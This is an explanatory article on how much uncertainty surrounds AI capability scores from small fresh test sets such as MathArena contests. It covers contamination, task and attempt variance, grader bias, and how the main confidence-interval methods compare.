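# Statistical power and uncertainty in small held-out test sets for AI capability claims

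## Fresh test tasks and the claims made from them

Developers and outside evaluators often test a new AI model's abilities on a few dozen problems, recent enough that the model should not have seen them in training. Statistical power is the chance that such a test detects a real difference. With so few problems, power is often low, and luck alone can move a score by ten percentage points or more. The number of problems needed depends on the size of the difference to be detected and the kind of claim someone wants to make.

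A task is one question, problem or job that an evaluator scores, in the simplest case as solved or not solved. An attempt is one run of a model on one task. *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), guidance from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, calls these "test items" and "trials". Language models choose their words partly at random, so a model may solve a task on one attempt and miss it on the next. From ten attempts at one task, an evaluator can learn a good deal about the model's performance on that task but very little about its performance on others. Evaluators usually report a score that NIST, the US standards agency, describes as the proportion of correct outputs across a benchmark's items.

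Models learn from large amounts of text, much of it from the web. The training cutoff is the date after which nothing, or almost nothing, was added to that text. If a test was online before the cutoff, the model may have been trained on the questions and their answers. Türkoğlu (2026), in *Large Language Models*, defines this contamination as test material appearing in training, so that high scores can reflect memory instead of skill. Deleting known tests from the training text only partly solves the problem. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, point out that questions also leak in through other datasets that reuse them, and possibly through distillation, where developers train one model on another's output.

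Evaluators have two main ways around the problem. The first is to keep the tasks secret, as NIST does in a programme that PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program to Benchmark Performance* described in July 2026. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that secrecy makes independent checks harder. The second is to use tasks newer than the model's training cutoff, so whether a task counts as fresh depends on the model. Anthropic's *How up-to-date is Claude's training data?* puts the cutoff of Claude Fable 5 at January 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1* puts that of the next version at June 2026. Tasks from a contest held in February 2026 are therefore fresh for Fable 5 but not for Fable 5.1.

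### MathArena and the supply of new problems

Mathematics contests are a natural source of fresh tasks because organisers write new problems every year and vet them for originality. For the public test *MathArena*, Balunovic, Dekoninck and colleagues (2025) run leading models on the problems soon after each contest ends, usually within hours and at most within a few days, using the settings each provider recommends. Each model attempts every problem four times, and its score is the average. Software checks final answers, and people review the cases where it disagrees with a second, model-based checker. When a contest requires proofs, two human judges grade each one. The 2025 study covered 162 problems.

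| Contest in 2025 | What the model must produce | Problems |
|---|---|---|
| AIME (US high-school olympiad qualifier) | Final answer | 30 |
| HMMT February (Harvard-MIT tournament) | Final answer | 30 |
| BRUMO (Brown University) | Final answer | 30 |
| CMIMC (Carnegie Mellon University) | Final answer | 40 |
| USAMO (US olympiad) | Proof | 6 |
| IMO (international olympiad) | Proof | 6 |
| Project Euler (online programming problems) | Final answer, with code | 20 |

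AIME, the contest that developers quote most, consists of two papers of 15 problems each, so one problem is worth 3.3 percentage points of the combined score. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999 (UK AI Security Institute, *AIME 2026*), which makes scoring simple.

Problems from a recent contest are not always new. Balunovic and colleagues searched the web for the 2025 problems and found that eight from AIME, more than a quarter of that contest, and one from HMMT were already online in similar form. Most of these were easy, and the team judged that they did not affect the overall results.

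Collecting more questions is hard because few contests a year are difficult for the best models, and the supply has shrunk since. By 2026 OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 97% on both AIME and HMMT, and Dekoninck, Jovanović and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Benchmarks*, report that MathArena has retired its contests and now takes its questions from new research papers. Thousands of papers appear every month, but most do not yield a usable question. The original procedure produced roughly 200 candidates a month, of which about 30 survived automatic filters and human review. A revised procedure produced 57 questions in August 2026. Each edition costs around $100 in model calls and takes a reviewer a day to check. Running the models on it costs extra, and the team skipped July for lack of money.

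Hard questions also need a lot of checking. When the team assembled Apex, a set of contest problems that the leading models of August 2025 all failed, 24 problems remained at a late stage, and the team discarded half of them as faulty after closer inspection. Even sound questions become outdated, and MathArena withdraws each monthly set of final-answer questions after three months. A careful group can therefore produce roughly a few dozen tasks at a time, and anyone who wants several hundred has to wait, pay much more, or accept older or easier ones.

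### How far luck moves 24 out of 30

Suppose a model makes one attempt at each of 30 new problems and solves 24, a score of 80%. Suppose also that 80% is its true rate, meaning that over an endless supply of similar problems it would solve four in five, and that success on one problem does not affect success on another. The chance of solving exactly $k$ problems out of 30 is then

$$P(k) = \binom{30}{k}\, 0.8^{k}\, 0.2^{30-k}$$

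For $k = 24$ this comes to 18%, so a model whose true rate is exactly 80% will get a different score more than four times in five. It solves 22 to 26 tasks about 75% of the time. In the remaining quarter of cases, by chance alone, the same model solves either 21 or fewer, for a score of 70% or lower, or 27 or more, for a score of 90% or higher.

The standard error condenses this into one number, the typical size of the chance error in an estimate. For a share $p$ of $n$ tasks it is

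$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}} = \sqrt{\frac{0.8 \times 0.2}{30}} \approx 0.073$$

or 7.3 percentage points, a little over two problems. Because $n$ sits under a square root, halving the error takes four times as many tasks, 120 instead of 30.

A 95% confidence interval is a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repetitions. The textbook formula extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed score, which for 24 out of 30 gives roughly 66% to 94%. The formula is crude for so small a sample, but it shows about how large the uncertainty is. The same result is compatible with a model that solves two problems in three and with one that solves more than nine in ten.

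Repeated runs of real models show part of this scatter. *A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025) reports 20 runs of each of nine models on several mathematics tests, changing only the random seed, the number that determines a model's random choices. Scores spread by 5 to 15 percentage points across seeds, and the spread was worst on the two small sets, of 30 and 40 problems. Because the problems stayed the same, this spread excludes the variation that comes from which problems a contest contains. The *Phi-4-reasoning Technical Report* (2025), on a Microsoft model, warns that comparisons from a single run on AIME 2025 can easily mislead. Averaging over several attempts, as MathArena does, reduces the scatter between runs but not the uncertainty from having only 30 problems.

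The remaining terms concern decisions. Say that long experience puts an older model's rate on such problems at 60%, and an evaluator wants to know whether the new model is better. The null hypothesis is the dull possibility that nothing has improved and the new model's rate is 60% too. The p-value is the chance, if the null hypothesis is true, of a result at least as impressive as the one observed. A 60% model solves 24 or more out of 30 only 1.7% of the time, so luck is a poor explanation here. Had the older model's rate been 70%, the p-value would have been 16%, and luck would have been a perfectly good one. (A p-value of 1.7% does not mean that the null hypothesis has a 1.7% chance of being true. The calculation starts by assuming that it is true.)

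An evaluator might decide before the test to announce an improvement over 60% only if the p-value is below 5%. By the same arithmetic, the new model would then need to solve at least 23 problems. A model no better than the old one would do so 4.4% of the time, which is the rule's false positive rate. The rule's power is its chance of detecting a real improvement. If the new model's true rate is 80%, the power is 76%, just under the 80% that researchers often aim for. If its true rate is 70%, the power is only 28%, so the test would miss a real gain of ten points about seven times in ten. These figures assume that the older model's rate is known exactly. If the evaluator also has to estimate that rate from a few dozen problems, chance variation in the older model's score affects the comparison too.

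### What people claim from small sets

The simplest claim is about a model's level, such as that it solves about 80% of problems like these. This claim needs one score and an interval around it. For a rough estimate, 30 tasks may be enough, since a score of 24 out of 30 rules out a true solve rate of 50%.

A claim that one model leads another depends on two scores, and chance affects both. In September 2026, MathArena asked models to write computer-checkable proofs of 53 recent research results. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 scored 47.2% and OpenAI's GPT-6.1 Sol scored 35.8%, or 25 problems against 19. Dekoninck and colleagues suggest that stronger coding might give Opus an edge on such work. That may be true, but if the scores came from two unrelated samples, the 11-point gap would have a standard error of about 9.5 points, so a lead of this size could easily be due to chance. Because both models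 faced the same problems, comparing their results problem by problem can be more precise.

A claim to first place is stronger, because the winner has to beat every other model. When Vals AI's *AIME* last updated its ranking, in April 2026, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview was first with 98.13% and two rivals shared 96.88%. The 1.25-point gap is less than one problem is worth in a 30-problem contest. Among many models of similar strength, the one on top is likely to have had some luck. Balunovic and colleagues account for this by giving each model a range of ranks, based on how many others score significantly better or worse. OpenAI's GPT-5 had the highest AIME score in their 2025 study, 95.0%, but its range on that contest was first to ninth. Over four contests and 130 problems, the range narrowed to first to fourth. Because the proof contests have only 6 to 12 problems, Dekoninck and colleagues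 do not rank models on them and use the results only to follow the field's progress.

Claims that a model cannot solve a type of problem rest on repeated failures, and a few failures prove little. A model that solves one problem in twenty will fail all 30 problems of a contest 21% of the time, and all 6 of an olympiad 74% of the time. After the 2025 olympiads, Epoch AI, a research group, observed that no model had solved either of the two problems with a difficulty rating of 9. Results on two problems are weak evidence about problems of that difficulty in general. Such claims also become outdated quickly. The best model released before the 2025 US olympiad scored just under 5% on it, and GPT-5.5 scored 98% on the 2026 one.

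Claims that a model "never" fails need the same care. Another MathArena test gives models false statements to prove. In the August 2026 edition, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra did not claim a proof in any of its 168 responses. This is impressive, but 168 is the number of attempts. The three editions then in use contained 163 statements in total, so the result covers fewer than 168 separate tasks.

Failing to find a difference between two models does not show that they are equal. The evaluator above, with 28% power against a ten-point gain, would usually miss a real gain of that size. A claim of equality needs a margin, say five points, and enough tasks to rule out any larger difference. Dekoninck and colleagues argue that their monthly sets have not leaked, citing the fact that models score about the same on editions from before and after the models' release. The strength of that evidence depends on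 how large a gap would have to be for the editions to reveal it.

To support a claim that an older test is contaminated, an evaluator instead looks for a model that does better on old tasks than on fresh ones, as Balunovic and colleagues did with the AIME contests of 2024 and 2025. The two contests consist of different problems, so one may have been easier, and each score has its own random error. For a model with a true success rate of 80% on both, and one attempt per problem, the difference between its scores on two 30-problem contests has a standard error of about 10 percentage points.

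## What a score on a few dozen tasks estimates

An 80% score on a 30-problem contest can estimate two different quantities, and its margin of error depends on which one the evaluator means. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026, NIST AI 800-3) calls them benchmark accuracy and generalized accuracy. Benchmark accuracy is a model's expected score on exactly the questions in the test. Generalized accuracy is its expected score on all potential questions similar to them. Averaging a model's scores over endless attempts at the same 30 problems would give its benchmark accuracy exactly, but its generalized accuracy would still be uncertain because another 30 problems might have been easier or harder.

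Benchmark accuracy is the right target when the questions themselves matter. *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) gives the examples of a driving test with published questions and a set of important open problems. But hardly anyone cares about the 30 problems of AIME 2025 for their own sake. A developer who quotes a contest score as evidence of mathematical ability is making a claim about generalized accuracy.

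Keller and colleagues compared ways of calculating intervals, using the results of 22 leading models on GPQA-Diamond (difficult questions in biology, physics and chemistry), BIG-Bench Hard (reasoning tasks) and Global-MMLU Lite (multilingual knowledge questions). The usual method averages the question scores and divides their standard deviation by $\sqrt{n}$ to get a standard error. According to NIST's *New Report*, which summarises the work, the resulting interval is valid for generalized accuracy but too wide for benchmark accuracy, because it counts differences in difficulty between questions as a source of error even though the benchmark's questions are fixed. Counting only the variation between repeated attempts gives a much narrower interval that is valid for benchmark accuracy. As a result, two models can differ significantly in benchmark accuracy but not in generalized accuracy, in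 which case the data do not show that the higher-scoring model would also do better on another test.

The team also tried generalized linear mixed models, which are common in other fields but rare in AI evaluation. These models estimate each AI system's ability and each question's difficulty, then use both to calculate the chance of a correct answer. On GPQA-Diamond, this gave about the same estimates of generalized accuracy as simple averaging, with the narrowest intervals of all the methods. The extra precision depends on extra assumptions, typically that question difficulties follow a bell curve. NIST notes that evaluators can partly check such assumptions against the data, but 30 tasks provide little evidence about the shape of a curve. The difficulty estimates can also help identify faulty questions. The estimates based on the 22 models' answers had little relation to the question writers'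 own difficulty labels.

### Variation between tasks and between attempts

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, splits the uncertainty in a score into two parts. Suppose a model solves task $i$ with probability $p_i$, and makes $K$ attempts at each of $n$ tasks. If the tasks are a random sample from a large population, the variance of its score (the square of the standard error) is

$$\frac{1}{n}\left(\operatorname{Var}(p_i) + \frac{\operatorname{E}[p_i(1-p_i)]}{K}\right)$$

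The first term measures how much solve rates differ between tasks. The second measures the variation between attempts at the same task, averaged over tasks. With a single attempt per task, the two always add up to $p(1-p)$, where $p$ is the average solve rate, so an evaluator can use the familiar formula $\sqrt{p(1-p)/n}$ without knowing the size of each term. The sizes matter once the evaluator adds attempts, because $K$ divides only the second term, while adding tasks shrinks both.

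In Miller's example, solve rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, so the variance between tasks is 1/12 and the average variance between attempts at the same task is 1/6. Compared with one attempt per task, two attempts cut the total variance by a third, four cut it by half, and no number of attempts can cut it by more than two thirds. On 30 tasks, the standard error falls from 9.1 percentage points with one attempt to 6.5 with four, and it never falls below 5.3. One attempt at each of 90 tasks also gives a standard error of 5.3 points.

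Measurements on real tests have found even less to gain from repeated runs. Zhou, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Can Repeated Running Buy?*, ran 16 models five times each on 99 recent problems from LeetCode, a website for programming practice. On average, a model's five runs all succeeded or all failed on about 80% of the problems, which leaves little variation for repetition to average out. Unlimited attempts would narrow the interval for generalized accuracy by only 14% for the median model and 23% for the most erratic one. *L2-Bench* (2026), a test of language-teaching skills with 1,000 tasks and three attempts at each, attributes 85–92% of the variance to differences between tasks.

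The split between variation across attempts at the same task and variation across tasks can differ a lot even between test sets with the same average score. NIST gives the example of two parts of BIG-Bench Hard, one made up of word problems about small tables and the other of judgements about whether an argument is logically valid. A group of models averaged roughly 83% on each. On the table problems, their results varied less between attempts at the same problem and more from one problem to another, so extra attempts would help less there.

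Miller advises against lowering a model's temperature, the setting that controls how much chance enters its choice of words, to make the model less random. In the evenly spread example, with true-or-false questions, a model at temperature zero always gives its likelier answer, so it gets each question either always right or always wrong. The variation between tasks triples from 1/12 to 1/4. The scores vary less from run to run, but they are a worse guide to how the model would do on other questions.

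Repeating tasks is still worthwhile when new ones are expensive. Zhou and colleagues calculate that on their test, a second attempt at each problem is worth making once a new problem costs more than about 3.5 times as much as an attempt, and five attempts are ideal when it costs roughly 70 to 90 times as much. Measuring the split also requires two or three attempts per problem. Their problems came from one website and they sampled at a fairly low temperature of 0.3, so the exact figures will not apply to other tests.

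### Four attempts at 30 problems

If a model averages 80% over four attempts at each of 30 problems, treating the 120 answers as independent results gives a margin of $1.96\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/120}$, or about ±7 points. Whether this margin is correct depends on what the score is meant to estimate and how much solve rates vary between problems.

| Solve rates on the 30 problems | Margin for benchmark accuracy | Margin for generalized accuracy |
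|---|---|---|
| 80% on every problem | ±7.2 points | ±7.2 points |
| Spread as Zhou and colleagues measured for Gemini 3 Flash | ±4.5 points | ±11.6 points |
| 24 problems always solved, 6 never | 0 | ±14.3 points |

In the last row, the model always solves the same 24 problems, so attempts two to four add no information, and the 120 answers provide exactly as much information as 30 would. The middle row uses a real model with a similar average, Google's Gemini 3 Flash, which solved 81% of the LeetCode problems. The pooled figure of ±7 is correct for both targets only if every problem is equally hard for the model. Otherwise it is too wide for benchmark accuracy and too narrow for generalized accuracy.

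Zhou and colleagues checked this with simulated data resembling the results of three of their models. Nominal 95% pooled intervals contained the true generalized accuracy only 60–72% of the time, but contained the true benchmark accuracy almost always. With correct intervals for generalized accuracy, they could no longer distinguish the models in 12 of the 15 adjacent pairs in their ranking.

MathArena's 2025 study (Balunovic et al.) uses the pooled formula, treating every answer as a separate trial and setting $N$ to the total number of answers, four per problem. This gives a margin of ±2.4 points for GPT-5's average of 91.25% over four contests. If GPT-5 solved each problem either every time or never, the margin for generalized accuracy would be ±4.9 points. The difference matters more on the 20 Project Euler problems, where GPT-5 scored 55% with a stated margin of ±10.9 points. For generalized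 accuracy, the margin could be as large as ±21.8 points, which gives a range of about 33% to 77%.

The pooled formula is a defensible, even cautious, way to estimate benchmark accuracy. It suits a claim such as that GPT-5 did better on AIME 2025 than the top 1% of human contestants, who faced the same problems, but not a claim about mathematical ability in general. Balunovic and colleagues support their method by drawing 100 answers per problem from several models and computing 25 separate four-attempt scores for each model. The scores were close together, but repeated runs on fixed problems don't measure the variation between tasks. They also point out that people trust small contests to rank human competitors, but those rankings are meant to show who did best on that day's problems, which is also a matter of benchmark accuracy. Their stronger evidence is that models rank similarly across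 contests, with correlations above 80% between AIME, HMMT and CMIMC. This suggests that the ranking holds beyond a single contest, but not that any one model's score is precise.

### Noise in the difference between two models

The choice of tasks matters less when an evaluator compares two models on the same tasks, because a hard problem tends to lower both scores. Wang measured the size of this effect using question-level results from more than 100,000 pairs of models on many tests. Wang calls the variation from the choice of questions "data noise" and the variation between attempts "prediction noise".

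When two models each attempt every question once, the variance of the difference between their scores is usually close to $p(1-p)$ per question, where $p$ is the accuracy of one of them. It would be about $2p(1-p)$ if the models were tested on separate, unrelated samples of questions, so using the same questions removes roughly half the variance. For two models near 80% on 30 problems, this reduces the standard error of the difference from 10.3 percentage points to 7.3.

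Wang explains the rule with a simple theory, which assumes that two models of similar strength have the same solve rate on each question. It also assumes that these rates follow a Beta$(p, 1-p)$ distribution, a U-shaped curve with most questions either very easy or very hard. Differences in difficulty then cancel out of the comparison, leaving only prediction noise. Each model contributes $p(1-p)/2$, for a total of $p(1-p)$.

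In real comparisons the cancellation is incomplete, but prediction noise is typically larger than the remaining data noise. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, the standard error from data noise was usually less than half that from prediction noise. Extra attempts at each question therefore help more when comparing models than when estimating a single model's score. Wang gives the example of models scoring near 50% on HumanEval, a test of 164 programming problems. A difference must be about 11 points to be statistically significant if the evaluator ignores that the models answered the same questions, 8 points if the evaluator compares them question by question, and 2 to 4 points if the evaluator also averages over many attempts. Zhou and colleagues found little benefit from repetition because they measured it for single models, where differences in question difficulty do not cancel.

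There are exceptions. On CRUXEval, another programming test, prediction noise was larger at a temperature of 0.8 and data noise was larger at 0.2, but the total noise barely changed. On multiple-choice tests where models score close to random guessing, the noise is larger than the rule predicts. Wang suspects that the rule holds so widely because today's models learn from similar data by similar methods, so it may fail for a model with unusual strengths. The measurements cover only tests with right and wrong answers and leave out the effect of related questions.

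### Related tasks count for less

The formulas so far treat each task as an independent draw, but many tests contain groups of related tasks. In DROP, a reading test, many questions share a passage. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages. If a model misunderstands a passage, it may get several questions wrong, so ten questions about one passage give less information about its reading ability than ten questions about ten different passages.

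Miller's remedy is the clustered standard error, an established method in the social sciences. For each group $c$, the evaluator takes the amounts by which the model's scores on the group's questions lie above or below its average on the whole test, and adds them up to a total $D_c$. Apart from a tiny correction, the clustered standard error is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sqrt{\sum_c D_c^2}$$

If results within groups are unrelated, deviations from the average partly cancel in each group's total, and the formula gives about the ordinary standard error. If the model tends to do well or badly on a whole group at once, the deviations cancel less and the standard error is larger. If results within each group are identical, each group counts as a single question.

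Using Anthropic's models, Miller found that the clustered standard error was 1.10 times the ordinary one on RACE-H (another reading test), 1.88 times on MGSM and 3.05 times on DROP. By the square-root rule, a ratio of 3.05 means the 9,622 DROP questions carried about as much information as 1,000 independent ones.

Related tasks add more uncertainty when the set is small. Thirty tasks written as three variants of each of ten ideas could carry as little information as ten independent tasks, which would raise the standard error of an 80% score from 7.3 to 12.6 percentage points. The clustered formula is unreliable with so few groups, so it is better to avoid writing related tasks. MathArena's current procedure does this in part by taking only one question from each research paper.

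### Whether fresh tasks are a random sample

All intervals for generalized accuracy assume that the tasks are a random sample from a population, but fresh tasks are not. Zhou and colleagues used the most recent public LeetCode problems as of 22 March 2026, and they acknowledge that these are all the problems from one period rather than a random sample. They call the wider population an idealisation and report intervals for accuracy both on these problems and on that population.

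The direction of the resulting error is hard to predict. A contest committee chooses a mix of easy and hard problems. If it keeps that mix stable, scores will vary less from year to year than the formula suggests. If it sets an unusually hard exam one year, all the problems tend to be harder and scores vary more. The 30 problems then behave partly like one large group, which can't be detected from a single contest's data.

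Evaluators also define the population by selecting the tasks. In MathArena's monthly sets, an AI model reads the abstracts of new papers and rejects around 95% of them. For the computer-checkable proofs on which Opus 5.5 scored 47.2%, a reviewer then keeps only the results whose proofs look feasible to write in that form. Dekoninck and colleagues report that models score close to zero without this step. The 47.2% is therefore a success rate on theorems that one experienced person judged within reach, and a stricter or more lenient reviewer would have produced a different number. In August 2026 the team began to favour questions that had been open until the source paper answered them, so earlier and later scores describe different populations.

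In the monthly results, Kimi K3.1 Pro's score on the final-answer questions fell from 64.2% in September to 45.7% in October, on about 50 questions each time. If each score averages four attempts, as in MathArena's contests, the pooled formula gives the difference a standard error of about 5 points, and the 18.5-point drop looks too large to be chance. If the model solves each question either every time or never, the standard error is closer to 10 points, and the drop is only borderline significant. It was also the largest change among the five models listed. The other four fell by 1 to 7 points, so the October questions may have been harder.

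If models' scores on one test correlate with their scores on a separately built test, that is some evidence that the scores measure more than performance on those particular tasks. Across 28 models, Dekoninck and colleagues found a correlation of 0.95 between scores on their final-answer questions and scores on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, whose problems human experts write. This supports comparisons between models of very different strength, but it does not show what share of research questions in general a model can answer.

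### Wrong answer keys and biased graders

The interval around a score does not account for errors in the answer key. If two of 30 reference answers are wrong, a model that solves all 30 problems scores 93.3%, almost 7 points too low. More attempts only narrow the interval around the wrong score. These errors matter most near the top of the scale, where faulty questions can outnumber the model's real failures. Two models graded with the same faulty key usually both lose the point, so the difference between their scores is less distorted than the scores themselves. Contest organisers and thousands of contestants check contest answers, but newly written tasks don't get that scrutiny. Dekoninck and colleagues say that their reviews of questions and outputs sometimes find errors, which they correct in later updates.

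Grading software can make mistakes of the same size. Balunovic and colleagues wrote their own program to read mathematical answers because a fairly accurate one was not good enough for such small contests. Misreading one answer in 120 lowers a model's score by 0.8 points, but a program that can't read a particular way of writing the answer may misread all four attempts at a question and lower the score by 3.3. In August 2026, MathArena switched to an AI grader for this job. On all of MathArena's earlier questions of this type, the grader agreed with the established verdict on 99.65% of responses, which is less than one disagreement per 120 answers.

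Grading is harder when there is no reference answer to match. *LiveMCPBench*, a test of how well AI agents use software tools, has an AI grader that writes new criteria for each task on every run. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) reports 23 runs of the same 95 tasks, with scores from 57.9% to 76.8% and a standard deviation of 5.4 points. Both the agent and the grader varied, so the figures do not show how much each contributed. If chance affected each task independently, the standard deviation would be at most about 4.7 points at the runs' average score. The excess is small enough to be chance, but it may also mean that something affected many tasks in a run at once.

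Repeating a whole test can reveal random grading errors, but not a consistent bias. For example, AI graders tend to prefer longer and more confident answers, so a model that writes at length can gain on every run. Evaluators usually defend an AI grader by showing that it agrees with human graders on a sample. Arawjo (2026), in *How to Run Statistics over LLM Judges and Trust the Results*, tested this defence in simulations and found it inadequate. For pass-or-fail grades, a Cohen's kappa of 0.81 (a measure of agreement beyond chance, where 1 is perfect) still came with a false positive rate of about 37%, instead of the intended 5%. For grades on a five-point scale, the risk was highest at agreement levels of 0.80 to 0.90, which researchers conventionally call almost perfect. This is probably because a statistical test detects a grader's remaining bias more easily when there is little random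 error, and the test cannot distinguish that bias from a real difference.

Arawjo also gives an example with real data, 860 student essays on four topics. Six AI models graded the essays, and their average grades agreed with human grades at a kappa of 0.66, which is usually considered substantial. A standard test on the AI grades found a significant difference between topics (p = 0.0002), but the grades that trained human raters gave the same essays showed no significant difference (p = 0.47).

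Arawjo recommends a correction called prediction-powered inference, in which people grade a random subset of the answers. The analyst uses this subset to estimate the AI grader's bias, adjusts the result, and widens the interval to reflect the uncertainty of the adjustment. With 30 human grades per topic, the false finding disappeared (p = 0.31). Across 300 random selections of essays for human grading, the corrected analysis produced a false finding 3.7% of the time. Arawjo's software, evalstats, requires at least 15 human grades per condition for this correction, and Arawjo advises 30. Following that advice on a set of 30 tasks means having people grade every answer.

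## Intervals for a single model's score

Several formulas, including the textbook one, can turn a count of solved tasks into a 95% interval. With only a few dozen tasks, the choice of formula matters, especially for scores near 0% or 100%. The formulas below cover the simple case of one attempt at each of $n$ unrelated tasks, and give intervals for generalized accuracy, the model's expected score on the wider population of tasks.

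### Four formulas

Suppose a model solves $k$ of $n$ tasks, a share of $\hat p = k/n$. The textbook interval is

$$\hat p \pm 1.96\sqrt{\frac{\hat p(1-\hat p)}{n}}$$

Statisticians call this the normal approximation. It relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), under which averages of many independent observations roughly follow a bell curve. For 27 of 30 tasks solved, it gives an interval of 79% to 101%, which extends past the maximum possible score. For 30 of 30, the estimated standard error is zero and the interval shrinks to the single point 100%, even though 30 successes don't prove that the model never fails. Both faults arise because the formula calculates the standard error from the observed score, so a lucky score near the top of the scale also makes the error look small.

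The Wilson interval, published in 1927, calculates the standard error from the true rate instead. The true rate is unknown, so the evaluator tries every possible value $\theta$, works out the standard error that a model with that rate would have, and keeps $\theta$ if the observed score lies within 1.96 of those standard errors. The lowest and highest values kept are the solutions of a quadratic equation. With $z = 1.96$ they are

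$$\frac{\hat p + \frac{z^2}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}} \;\pm\; \frac{\frac{z}{2n}}{1+\frac{z^2}{n}}\sqrt{4n\hat p(1-\hat p)+z^2}$$

For a model that solves 27 of 30 tasks, the 95% Wilson interval runs from 74% to 97%. Each endpoint is a true rate whose standard error, multiplied by 1.96, equals its distance from the observed 90%. On 30 tasks, the standard error is 8.0 points at the lower endpoint of 74.4% and 3.4 points at the upper endpoint of 96.5%. The middle of the interval is the score the model would have after roughly two more successes and two more failures, so it is closer to 50% than the observed score is.

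Clopper and Pearson's interval, from 1934, uses exact binomial probabilities instead of the bell curve. If a model solves $k$ tasks, the lower end of the interval is the success rate at which it would solve $k$ or more only 2.5% of the time, and the upper end is the rate at which it would solve $k$ or fewer only 2.5% of the time. The interval is guaranteed to contain the true rate at least 95% of the time, whatever that rate is. Because the number of solved tasks is always a whole number, the actual coverage is usually higher than 95%, and the interval is wider than it needs to be.

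A Bayesian evaluator starts from a prior, a probability distribution that describes what the true rate might be before the test, and updates it with the results. The convenient choice is a Beta$(a, b)$ distribution, because the updated distribution, called the posterior, is then simply

$$\text{Beta}(a + k,\; b + n - k)$$

With $a = b = 1$, every rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely under the prior. The 95% credible interval runs from the 2.5th to the 97.5th percentile of the posterior. If the prior is right, the true rate has a 95% probability of lying inside this interval. A confidence interval does not have this property, although people often read it as if it did.

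| Method | 24 of 30 | 27 of 30 | 30 of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 65.7–94.3% | 79.3–100.7% | 100–100% |
| Wilson | 62.7–90.5% | 74.4–96.5% | 88.6–100% |
| Clopper-Pearson | 61.4–92.3% | 73.5–97.9% | 88.4–100% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 62.5–90.4% | 74.2–96.4% | 88.8–99.9% |

The Wilson and Bayesian intervals are nearly the same, and the Clopper-Pearson interval is a little wider. The normal approximation differs more, even at 24 of 30, where both of its ends are 3 to 4 points higher than Wilson's. After a perfect score, the three better methods all give a lower bound of about 89% for the true rate, or about one failure in nine tasks.

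### How often the intervals contain the true rate

Suppose a model with a true success rate of 90% is tested on 30 tasks. The normal interval contains 90% when the model solves between 23 and 28 tasks, which happens 81% of the time. Most of the misses occur when the model scores above its true rate by luck. If it solves 29, the interval starts at 90.2%, and if it solves all 30, the interval shrinks to the single point 100%. The Wilson interval contains 90% when the model solves between 24 and 30 tasks, which happens 97% of the time.

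Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured coverage for 100 true rates drawn at random between 0 and 100%. For each rate, they simulated 200 tests at each of four sizes (3, 10, 30 and 100 tasks), and they repeated the whole exercise five times. The normal approximation fell below its nominal coverage at every size. Even with 100 tasks, its 95% intervals contained the true rate only 92.5% of the time. The Wilson and Bayesian intervals had close to 95% coverage throughout, while the Clopper-Pearson intervals were too wide. A better method could also have matched the normal approximation's coverage with narrower intervals.

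These faults also appear on real tests. Bowyer and colleagues used MathArena's data to compute normal intervals from each model's first attempt at the 15 problems of one AIME 2025 exam. Some of the intervals extended past the ends of the scale or had zero width. The same faults appeared on a 20-task test in which AI agents spell out words with 26 tools, one for each letter.

The simulation favours the Bayesian interval because it draws the true rates from the same uniform distribution that the interval uses as its prior, which makes the interval's average coverage correct by construction. Bowyer and colleagues therefore also drew the true rates from other distributions, such as those for mostly strong or mostly weak models. The Bayesian intervals' coverage was then further from nominal, but they generally still did no worse than the normal approximation. The Wilson interval uses no prior,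 so its good results don't depend on a matching one.

Arawjo, whose *evalstats* software appeared in September 2026, ran a harsher test. The simulations used 12 fixed pass rates between 2% and 98%, seven of them within ten percentage points of 0% or 100%. Each combination of pass rate and test size had 2,000 simulated tests. Average coverage of the 95% intervals was as follows:

| Method | 15 tasks | 30 tasks | 100 tasks |
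|---|---|---|---|
| Normal approximation | 69.1% | 80.3% | 91.3% |
| Student's t | 72.2% | 83.5% | 91.4% |
| Bootstrap | 69.4% | 79.7% | 91.4% |
| Wilson | 95.6% | 95.9% | 94.6% |
| Bayesian, uniform prior | 96.7% | 94.4% | 94.7% |
| Bayesian, Jeffreys prior | 96.3% | 95.0% | 95.1% |

The usual textbook remedy for small samples is Student's t, which replaces 1.96 with a slightly larger number. This doesn't help when the estimated standard error is zero, because the interval still has zero width. The Jeffreys prior, a Beta distribution with $a = b = \tfrac12$, gives more weight to rates near 0 and 100%.

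The normal interval contained the true rate only 17% of the time for one combination of pass rate and test size, far below its average coverage. A model with a true rate of 98% gets a perfect score on 15 tasks 74% of the time, and the normal interval is then the single point 100%, which excludes the true rate. The lowest coverage for any combination was 95% for Clopper-Pearson, 91% for Wilson, 89% for the Bayesian interval with the Jeffreys prior and 81% with the uniform prior. Arawjo recommends Wilson for pass-or-fail results. The Jeffreys interval did marginally better on a measure that combines width and coverage, but Arawjo preferred to keep the software's methods non-Bayesian.

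When Arawjo instead drew small random samples from the results of large existing benchmarks, the normal approximation did better, with coverage of 91% at 30 tasks and 95% at 100. The simulated pass rates were more extreme than those of many real tests. But frontier models now commonly score above 90% on contest mathematics, so the simulation's lower coverage figures are probably the better guide there.

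The bootstrap is popular but unreliable for small samples. The analyst draws 30 results at random from the 30 observed ones, allowing repeats, and records the average. After thousands of repetitions, the middle 95% of the averages forms the interval. The method doesn't assume a bell curve, but it can only reuse results already in the sample. If the model solved all 30 tasks, every redrawn sample also scores 100%. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 redraws per interval and still found coverage too low. Arawjo tried several refinements of the method and strongly advises against bootstrap intervals for fewer than 100 items.

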